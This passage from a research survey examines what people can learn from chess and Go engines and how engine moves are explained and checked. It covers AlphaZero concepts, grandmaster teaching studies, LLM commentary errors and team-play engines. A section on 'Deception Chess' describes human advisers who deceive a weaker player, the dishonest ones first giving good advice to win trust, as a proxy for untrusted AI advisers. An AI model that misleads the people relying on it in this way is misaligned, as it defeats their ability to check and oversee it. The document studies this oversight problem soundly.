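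| Where in the network | Rank, grandmasters' games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (last shared layer) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer may contain concepts absent from human games. They searched for concepts there and in layer 23.

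The gap doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. A direction need not be a concept, and rank counts every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. The gap might also arise because AlphaZero's games contain stranger positions. The nearly equal ranks at the input are only weak evidence against this, since two sets of games can use the same squares and pieces in very different combinations. If the ranks for two sets of human games, say from different centuries, also differed by 5%, the gap between AlphaZero and grandmasters would not be unusual.

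### Queen to c1

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened Black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1, the first step in regrouping White's pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

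They describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it. Players already know how to regroup and switch the attack from one side to the other, but it is surprising that AlphaZero does this when a direct attack looks so promising.

A second concept also has familiar parts. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move 9.Be3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. This matters in one line where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White would be losing there if the pawn were still on h7, but its move to h6 weakens Black's king enough for White to stand better.

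To relate this concept to human ones, the researchers built a graph of links between concept directions. The concept's links to space and to recapturing pieces gave the strongest clues, but those two ideas describe the puzzles only loosely.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, as a chess blogger notes in Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. All hold or have held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase:

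1. The players chose moves in a first set of puzzles and described their thinking.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. They chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last phase at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous.

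| Player | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players were appreciative, calling ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a position as "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do". In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. A grandmaster could explain the queen move in ordinary terms (it stops a knight from reaching e4 and protects f4) but called the plan to push the pawn "not natural".

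Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn which concepts matter in which kinds of position, and then stop considering other concepts there. AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and more readily switches play from one side of the board to the other. If Schut and colleagues are right, much of what they found outside the overlap between human knowledge and AlphaZero's is human concepts combined in ways people rarely consider.

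### Did the players learn the concepts?

The improvement is probably not just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain seven standard errors above zero. But for 13 whole-number changes with that average and that mix of rises and falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If each of the 10 concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least 8 rising would have been about 5%.

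A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group for the grandmasters, although the experiment with networks compared students taught with prototypes to students taught with random positions. A control group could have solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, or could have studied solutions for an unrelated concept instead.

Without this, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a concept or just learned what kind of puzzle to expect. After a dozen examples in which the natural move was wrong, a grandmaster might look harder for a quiet, odd-looking one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level always look for such moves. At least one participant, Kramnik, also already knew AlphaZero well, because he had studied its games for McGrath and colleagues.

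The blogger on Lichess suggests instead that the grandmasters knew the ideas but missed a critical move in their calculations. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a pawn move is a standard idea, and the hard part is seeing that the queen sacrifice works several moves later. This could explain the low scores in the first phase, but it explains the improvement less easily, because studying a few solutions shouldn't make a world-class player much better at calculating. It might still help them decide which lines to calculate.

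Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of success. When only one plan keeps the advantage, as with the queen move to c1, matching AlphaZero means finding the best move. In other positions, a player's move might be as good as AlphaZero's and still count as a failure. Checking the players' moves with a different strong engine would show whether they were playing better or only more like AlphaZero.

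The result is still encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from stronger systems, because examples seem to have helped without any explanation in words. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Professional Go players have studied superhuman programs for years, and their game records provide a much larger sample. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they used KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's choice.

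The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began playing new sequences of moves earlier in the game. The table compares the move that first made each game's sequence new with all other moves. The numbers are points on the researchers' quality index, relative to the other moves before 2016.

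| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were almost as good, and better than familiar moves had been before.

Players might simply have memorized the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues found three results that memorization can't fully explain:

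- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was not in any earlier game, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players gave better replies after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendations.

These findings suggest that players learned something general. But KataGo's evaluations were the measure of play quality, so playing more like KataGo counts as improvement, even in positions where those evaluations might be wrong.

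Comparing periods can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but one group of players provides a partial control. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes another Go study, in which players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

### AlphaZero's influence on chess players

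Most of the evidence that chess players have learned new ideas from AI comes from Magnus Carlsen, who has achieved the highest classical rating in history. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta treated AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment and concluded that at least Carlsen had learned and adopted its new ideas. Carlsen said much the same in June 2019, calling AlphaZero a "hero" and describing a big change in style.

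Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) reproduces the economists' abstract along with a sceptical reply from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen lists only a few new ideas, including pushing the h-pawn, occasionally putting the queen in the corner, and returning to some early 20th-century openings. He thinks easier access to online games has improved human play far more than these ideas have, and he doubts that AlphaZero explains much of Carlsen's unbeaten year in 2019.

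Bilalić and colleagues measured move quality in over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that it rose fairly steadily for four decades. Neural engines had made no significant difference to the best players by 2021. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier conference abstract by Bilalić and Vaci, had reported a substantial gain from neural engines, but it used only 2.8 million decisions.

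The contrast with Go is not surprising, because chess players had already been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade when AlphaZero appeared, while Go players had never had one. A few new ideas can also change a player's style without raising the average quality of their moves by much.

Weaker players may have gained more than stronger ones. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million tournament games and found that draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% after it. The increase also appeared when the same two players met again with the same colours. Stronger players draw more often, so this looks like a general improvement. After the pandemic, players rated 2000 drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and players rated 1700 drew about as often as players rated 1906 had.

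The timing fits the release of Stockfish 12 in September 2020, but it also fits other changes during the pandemic. The data don't include moves or show who used an engine. Even if engines are the cause, players could have gained from memorizing better openings without learning any new concept.

### A teaching experiment with a control group

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of controlled test that the grandmaster study lacked, using a much simpler game. Players made ten moves through a network, and each link they followed gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy in under five minutes.

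The researchers put 1,155 people into 30 populations of five generations each. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. Players in later generations could choose a player from the previous generation to learn from. Everyone got new networks to solve, so copying old moves wouldn't help.

In the populations without programs, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations with programs, people in every generation learned it, although the programs were present only in the first generation. About 30% to 50% of the people in these populations could also describe the strategy in writing.

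People can therefore learn an idea from a machine, use it on new problems and pass it on. But this idea can be stated in one sentence ("accept losses early"), and the higher scores made its value obvious. AlphaZero's concepts lack both advantages. Even the researchers who found them struggle to describe them, and the benefit of a good maneuver may not appear for 20 moves.

### Learning through conversation

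The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see AlphaZero's reply. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that the model teach.

Agentic interpretability is a conversation in which a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to fit. In a hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model detects that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with complex positional play. It introduces a new word for a concept that has no human name, sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions.

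To measure understanding, Kim and colleagues treat a concept as a function *f* that assigns a value *c* to a position, or to a position and a move. After the lesson, the person predicts *c* for new positions, and the researchers compare these predictions with *f*.

The grandmaster study didn't directly test whether players understood a concept, because they had to find AlphaZero's move, which may depend on several concepts and a lot of calculation. Each concept's weights give every position a score, so researchers could instead show a player two lines and ask which one contains more of the concept. Guessing would be right half the time, and a player who understood the concept should do better, even without being able to calculate who wins.

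This kind of teaching depends on a cooperative model that can explain itself accurately. Kim and colleagues point out that models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior, and they consider it better to study a network's internals directly when a model might be deceptive. Researchers could combine the two approaches, for example by altering a model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the effects.

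When nobody can calculate *f*, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring results instead, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating rises. A gain of 20 points raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to only about 53%, so distinguishing the gain from luck would take several hundred games. Ratings are also relative, so they might not change at all if everyone learned the same concept.

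## Whether explanations help people follow and check engine moves

Anyone can get an engine's evaluation of a chess position in seconds, but it is much harder to find out the reasons for it. Cui and colleagues quote a 2026 interview in which Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said that people had "lost the ability to argue" with engines. Players can still disagree with an engine, he said, but "we have lost the ability to explain why". In an interview with ChessBase (2026), he said that players are flooded with information, and that the hard part is making sense of it and knowing what to rely on during a game.

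An explanation of an engine's move can be meant to persuade a player that the move is good, to help the player choose better moves, or to report how the engine reached its choice. An explanation that does one of these may not do the others. "The rook belongs on the open file" might convince a player, and lead to good moves in similar positions, even if the engine chose the move because of a tactic eight moves later.

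In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 by what they examined. Most dealt with judging positions and choosing moves, and fewer with explanation or with people and machines working together.

### Empty explanations

People may be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with online workers who solved up to ten practice puzzles about forks and pins and then five test puzzles. When workers chose a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third got informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

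Shymanski and colleagues conclude that most explanations make people more satisfied, whatever their quality. They criticize the common practice of comparing a new kind of explanation with no explanation, since almost any explanation would do better than none. Empty explanations make a better baseline, and performance on new puzzles is a better measure than satisfaction. They describe their work as still in progress. People wrote all the explanations, so the experiment doesn't test whether a program can produce good ones.

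### What a player can check

Some claims about a position are easy to check without trusting whoever makes them. Suppose White has a king on h1 and rooks on a6 and b5, and Black has only a king on e7. An engine reports mate in two, starting with the rook move from b5 to b7. The rook on a6 controls the sixth rank (row) and the rook on b7 controls the seventh, so Black's king can go only to d8, e8 or f8. After any of these replies, the rook on a6 moves to a8 and gives checkmate. A beginner can check all three replies and be certain that the engine is right.

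Suppose an engine gives White +0.80 in a complicated middlegame, and a commentator explains that White has the safer king and the better bishop. A player may be able to confirm both points, but the more important claim is that White's advantage will last against any defence. Shannon estimated a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, so ten moves by each side allow about 10<sup>30</sup> continuations, most of which end in positions that somebody still has to evaluate. A player could refute the claim about White's advantage by finding one good defence, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

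Explanations are therefore most reliable for the moves that players least need explained. Press and Golubev left forced mates out of their study of explanations because the mating line already explains the move. Players can check long forced wins in principle, but no player could work through every defence to a 60-move tablebase win.

### Turning an engine's lines into words

Cui and colleagues tested whether plain-language descriptions help people play the moves an engine recommends. For each puzzle, they took Stockfish's best moves and its best answers to the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn. A language model then turned these lines into a short description.

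Thirty students each worked on 30 tactical puzzles from a children's chess book. They had no help on ten puzzles, the book's own explanation on another ten, and a description by OpenAI's o3 model on the last ten. The researchers rotated the puzzles between groups of students so that each puzzle appeared in all three conditions. They used the Lichess formula to score the winning chance in the final position. They calculated this score twice, once with the opponent playing only the engine's main line and once with the opponent choosing whichever of three replies the student handled worst.

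| Opponent's replies | No description | Book's explanation | o3's description | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.722 |
| Worst of three | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.722 |

In the harder test, the book's explanations closed about a third of the gap between unaided and best play, and o3's closed just over a quarter. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 30 students and their scores varied widely (standard deviation about 0.13). But o3's descriptions had helped more than the book's when the opponent kept to the main line. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's descriptions cover the main line well but prepare a player less well for other replies.

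Students could often have improved just by following instructions. In one puzzle, the book's description and o3's both start by telling White to take a piece on d5 with the queen. The book adds that if Black recaptures, a knight check on c7 wins the queen back. A student can check this in a few seconds, but can also play the moves without understanding them. o3 gives the same moves but calls the piece on d5 a pawn when it is a knight. The experiment didn't test students afterwards on new puzzles without help, so it shows that descriptions help people carry out a plan, but not whether they learned anything.

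Cui and colleagues also had two language models play 100 Lichess puzzles with different kinds of help. The models faced the worst of three replies at each turn, as in the harder test for students.

| Help given to the player | o3 | gpt-oss-120b (a weaker player) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the puzzle's concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description o3 wrote from the concept names | 0.648 | 0.475 |
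| Description o3 wrote from Stockfish's lines | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| Stockfish's lines themselves | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best possible | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Concept names, such as "fork" or "king safety", made no real difference to o3 and helped the weaker model somewhat. o3's descriptions of the concepts helped more, partly because o3 had added concrete moves. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the descriptions from concept names, o3 played worse with them (0.519) than with no help.

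Even if research on human concepts inside networks produced a perfect list of the concepts in a position, a player might still not know what to do. For example, the label "fork" doesn't specify which piece should move or what happens if the opponent can reply with a check.

### Ideas that apply to other positions

A description of the best moves in one position may be useless in the next, so Press and Golubev test whether the ideas in an explanation apply more widely. They start with a position in which Stockfish rates one move clearly higher than another, and have it continue the game in several ways after each move. They then give a language model eight of the resulting positions and ask for up to three rules, each a small program that should return True for positions reached through the better move and False for those reached through the worse one.

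They then test each rule on 24 new positions in three groups of eight:

- positions reached through the better move, with the advantage intact
- positions reached through the worse move
- "nearby" positions, where the player chose the better move but lost the advantage later

A rule's score is its accuracy in the group where it does worst. For example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" distinguished positions after the better move from those after the worse one. But it was also true of a nearby position where the advantage was gone, so the pawn was an accidental detail.

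When Press and Golubev asked eight language models directly for rules, the average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. Their method, BinProp, raised the averages to between 0.17 and 0.30. BinProp has a model propose 100 general rules, one at a time. It keeps those that are true more often in good positions than in bad ones, provided they don't overlap too much with better rules. It then explains a move by picking the rules that best fit the positions that follow.

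These scores are low even after the improvement. A program that answered True or False at random for each position would average about 0.35, since it would get half of each group right on average and somewhat fewer in its worst group. Rules can do worse than this because they often give the same answer for nearly every position from the same starting point. A rule that always answers True gets every negative position wrong and scores zero. BinProp's rules are less brittle than those the models produced directly, but most still fail to distinguish positions that have the advantage from those that don't.

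Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where all the players agreed, they chose BinProp's 74.6% of the time, but with only 71 choices the interval was even wider.

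Press and Golubev acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether a rule reflects the engine's own reasoning. BinProp uses Stockfish's moves and evaluations, not the internals of its network. They also tested an earlier method that selects concepts using probes on Leela's network and has a language model write about them. With the best of the eight models, this method scored 0.05, compared with 0.03 for asking the model directly and 0.30 for BinProp. Starting from a network's activations didn't by itself lead to ideas that applied to other positions.

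Rules that are easy to read can still suggest bad moves. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, tested seven rules, including ones for forks, pins and checks, by using each to suggest up to three moves in positions from 5,000 games. The moves from all seven rules were further from Stockfish's preferred moves than random moves were. A rule that finds forks, for example, may not account for whether the opponent can take the forking piece.

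But the comparison is rather unfair to the rules. The measure adds up the errors of all the suggested moves, so a rule that suggests three moves tends to look worse than a rule that suggests one. Each rule was also scored only on the positions where it applied, while the random moves came from all positions. Five of the seven rules were closer than random moves to Maia's version for players rated 1100. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

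### False claims in chess commentary

Language models write fluent commentary that can be wrong about basic facts. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected 325 positions, each with a move for the models to explain to a club player. They used a language model to split each comment into small factual claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4", and check them with chess software. For 125 of the positions, they also measured how many of the ideas in an expert's commentary appeared in the commentary being tested.

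Some models wrote their comments both with and without tools. The tools included Stockfish and programs that list legal moves or show which squares a piece attacks.

| Model | False claims without tools | False claims with tools | Expert ideas covered without tools | Expert ideas covered with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
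| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Tools made the comments more accurate but didn't always make them more informative. GPT-5.4 covered no more of the experts' ideas with tools than without them. Gemini covered fewer with tools because it ran out of tool calls on 25 of the 125 positions and wrote nothing for them. Most of the errors that remained with tools were about tactics, such as whether an attack works or whether the opponent has a defence, which are the points players would most want explained.

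Without tools, the models were also poor at recognizing bad moves. Hebbar and colleagues used a scale on which 100 means that a model criticizes every bad move and no good one. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools and 97.6 with them. The improvement shows that GPT-5.4 could pass on Stockfish's verdict, but doesn't show that it could judge a move on its own.

The true error rates may be higher than those in the table. Four experienced players checked a sample of 50 claims and usually agreed with the automatic check when it rejected a claim. When it accepted one, they agreed between 14% and 57% of the time, depending on the player, although it accepted only 15 claims in the sample. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may make fewer mistakes.

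Fluent writing can also mislead a language model acting as a judge, just as an empty explanation can satisfy people. This happened with an earlier automatic method, in which a language model rates commentary with the help of engine analysis and a reference comment. It gave one comment 4.9 out of 5 although two of the comment's three main claims were false. Among GPT-5.4's comments without tools, the method gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of those with mostly false claims, the same share as for all its comments.

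### A model that plays and explains

Commentary usually explains a move somebody else has chosen. Bhaskar and colleagues built a model called QUEEN that both chooses a move and explains it. They connected Leela's BT5 network to a small language model, so the language model can use Leela's activations while it writes. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square, and then showed the language model examples of explanations.

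The rest of the training resembles AlphaZero's, with explanations in place of scores. QUEEN names three promising moves and explains the position after each one. Another language model combines these into one explanation of the original position, including why the other moves are worse. QUEEN then learns to write the combined explanation directly. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating on Lichess rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Each estimate is rough because it comes from only 32 games.

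The main version of the method took its first examples from explanations written by a large language model. A variant used templates based on the terms of Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation instead. The variant started out stronger, at 2115, and still led by 2497 to 2346 after three more rounds. Explanations built from simple human concepts were therefore at least as good a starting point for learning to play.

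QUEEN's moves are more reliable than the reasons it gives for them. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its recommended move was acceptable 97.1% of the time, but the whole line it gave in support was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time, where a mistake is a move that lowers the expected score by at least 10 percentage points. A player who checked the line would often find an error and might wrongly reject a good move. A language model rated how well QUEEN's explanations used chess ideas at 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which plays much worse chess. Ratings by language models are weak evidence, for the reasons Hebbar and colleagues found, but these suggest that better play doesn't automatically produce better explanations.

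QUEEN could copy Leela's choice and make up reasons for it. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues used 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, so it doesn't simply copy. This still doesn't show that the reasons in the text determine the move. Researchers could test that by changing a reason partway through an explanation, for example by stating that a pinned piece is free to move, and seeing whether QUEEN changes its recommendation.

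### Which pieces matter to the engine

Saliency methods show which pieces matter most by colouring the board instead of using words. They remove or change one piece at a time and measure how much the engine's score or preferred move changes. SHAP, a related method, divides the score among the pieces by adding them in every possible order and averaging each piece's effect. Cui and colleagues list both among the ways researchers have tried to explain engine moves.

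Suppose an engine scores a position as 0 without White's queen and bishop, 3 with only the bishop, 9 with only the queen, and 16 with both, because together they threaten mate, which adds 4 points. Starting with both pieces, removing the bishop lowers the score by 7 and removing the queen lowers it by 13. These drops add up to 20, more than the whole score, because both include the 4 points for the mating threat. SHAP averages what each piece adds without and with the other. The bishop gets the average of 3 and 7, which is 5, and the queen gets the average of 9 and 13, which is 11, so the two shares add up to 16.

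Both methods measure the engine's actual behaviour, so their output can't include a pawn that isn't on the board. But they show which pieces matter, not why. In the experiment on Leela's BT4 network described earlier, removing an apparently irrelevant pawn made Leela far more likely to choose a mating move. A saliency map would correctly highlight that pawn, but a player looking at the map would probably not understand why it mattered. Removing pieces can also produce positions unlike any in the network's training data.

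### Advice from people who may be lying

The explanations discussed so far were meant to help. A harder test is whether a weaker player can benefit from stronger advisers when some of them are trying to make the player lose. Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, suggested testing this with chess. The player would represent people who ask AI systems for help with AI safety without knowing which systems are honest. LessWrong's *Chess* page dates the proposal to October 25, 2023.

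*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player with an estimated rating of 800 to 900 faced a version of the engine Komodo that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three stronger players advised the player in a group chat, but two of them were secretly trying to make the player lose. The player won in about two and a half hours.

The player won without working out that Zane was the honest adviser. At the end, the player thought there was a 70% chance that it was one of the dishonest advisers. That adviser had argued against a queen move Zane recommended and suggested an alternative that turned out to be the best move. Later, Zane suggested giving up a pawn's support to reach a simple winning endgame, but the others rejected the idea as suspicious. The dishonest advisers had mostly given good advice in the first half of the game to gain trust, and Komodo made several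 simple mistakes.

The gap in skill was wider in the second game, where a beginner received advice from three players rated about 1900, two of them again dishonest. The beginner lost. The decisive mistake was capturing a rook in the corner with a knight, which the honest adviser called a horrible blunder. With time running out, the beginner made the capture at once, but said afterwards that they had been sure the adviser who suggested it was lying.

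The advisers in the second game could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead because the beginner couldn't follow longer lines. They had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify good moves. This fits the difference between a forced mate and a lasting advantage. When the player can't follow concrete lines, a false general argument may sound as convincing as a true one.

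Two games are too few to show how often such advice helps. They differed in the player, the advisers, the opponent and the player's knowledge of the rules of notation, so the wider gap in skill may not have caused the loss. Nobody played the same opponent without advice. A better experiment would give many players the same positions with no advisers, with only honest ones, or with a mix of honest and dishonest ones. Comparing the results would show whether people gain more from the honest advice than they lose from the dishonest advice. Positions where the best move has no quick tactical proof would make the test better, since a player can check such a proof without trusting anyone.

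### Engines that allow for a weaker partner

A strong engine could also help people by choosing moves they can follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) point out that players often take an engine's advice and then can't find the right continuation. They propose calling a move interpretable if a weaker player can take over afterwards and still play well. By this definition, a move can be interpretable without any explanation in words.

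The tests used two kinds of team game. In the first, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or the weak member of the team would play it, and the two members couldn't consult each other. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong member named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member chose a move with it. The weak member was always Maia, set to play like a person rated 1100.

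The researchers built three strong partners and compared each with a small version of Leela:

- Maia's own network with a search added
- an engine that looks two plies ahead and allows for each possible result of the coin tosses, or for the moves the weak partner might choose
- Leela with further training on team games alongside Maia

All three did better than Leela in both games. The look-ahead engine's team scored 66.5% in the coin-toss game, and the team led by Maia with search scored about 60% in hand and brain. But all three were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess. Playing alone against Leela, the coin-toss version of the look-ahead engine scored 14.0%, and Maia with search scored 0.5%.

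In the coin-toss games, the look-ahead engine's own moves reduced its chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves reduced that chance by 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner, and this improvement was larger than the loss from the engine's own slightly weaker play. The engine was also better at setting problems for the weak player on the other team, so helping its partner explains only part of its advantage over Leela.

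This is good evidence that the best move for an engine isn't always the best move for a weaker partner, and that researchers can train engines to account for the difference. It doesn't show that people would benefit, because the weak partner was always a program. The look-ahead engine also had an exact model of how that partner would play, and a real person is harder to predict.

Such an engine might do more to help people play well than to help them check its moves. A player who gets easier positions will make fewer mistakes but may be no better at noticing when the engine's evaluation is wrong. In the coin-toss game, the weak player never had to decide whether to trust the strong one.

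### People and engines in correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. They can compare several engines, play out different continuations, and look for positions that engines misjudge, such as fortresses. Correspondence chess is therefore the closest thing chess has to expert oversight of engines under good conditions.

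At the top level, nearly all of these games now end in draws, which makes it hard to tell how much the people contribute. A player who wins five games out of 100 and draws the rest scores only 52.5%, an advantage of about 17 Elo points. The draws might mean that engines alone already play well enough to avoid losing from almost any position, or that skilled people have corrected the engines' remaining mistakes.

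The results also don't compare a person using an engine with the engine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish between helping a person play better and synergy, in which the person and the machine together do better than either alone. The students in Cui and colleagues' experiment improved with help but still scored well below Stockfish. In correspondence chess, both sides usually have engines, so a win might come from better judgement, faster computers or more patience. To measure what people add, organizers would have to match people using engines against the same engines alone, with the same hardware and time, and start from unbalanced positions so that fewer games are drawn.
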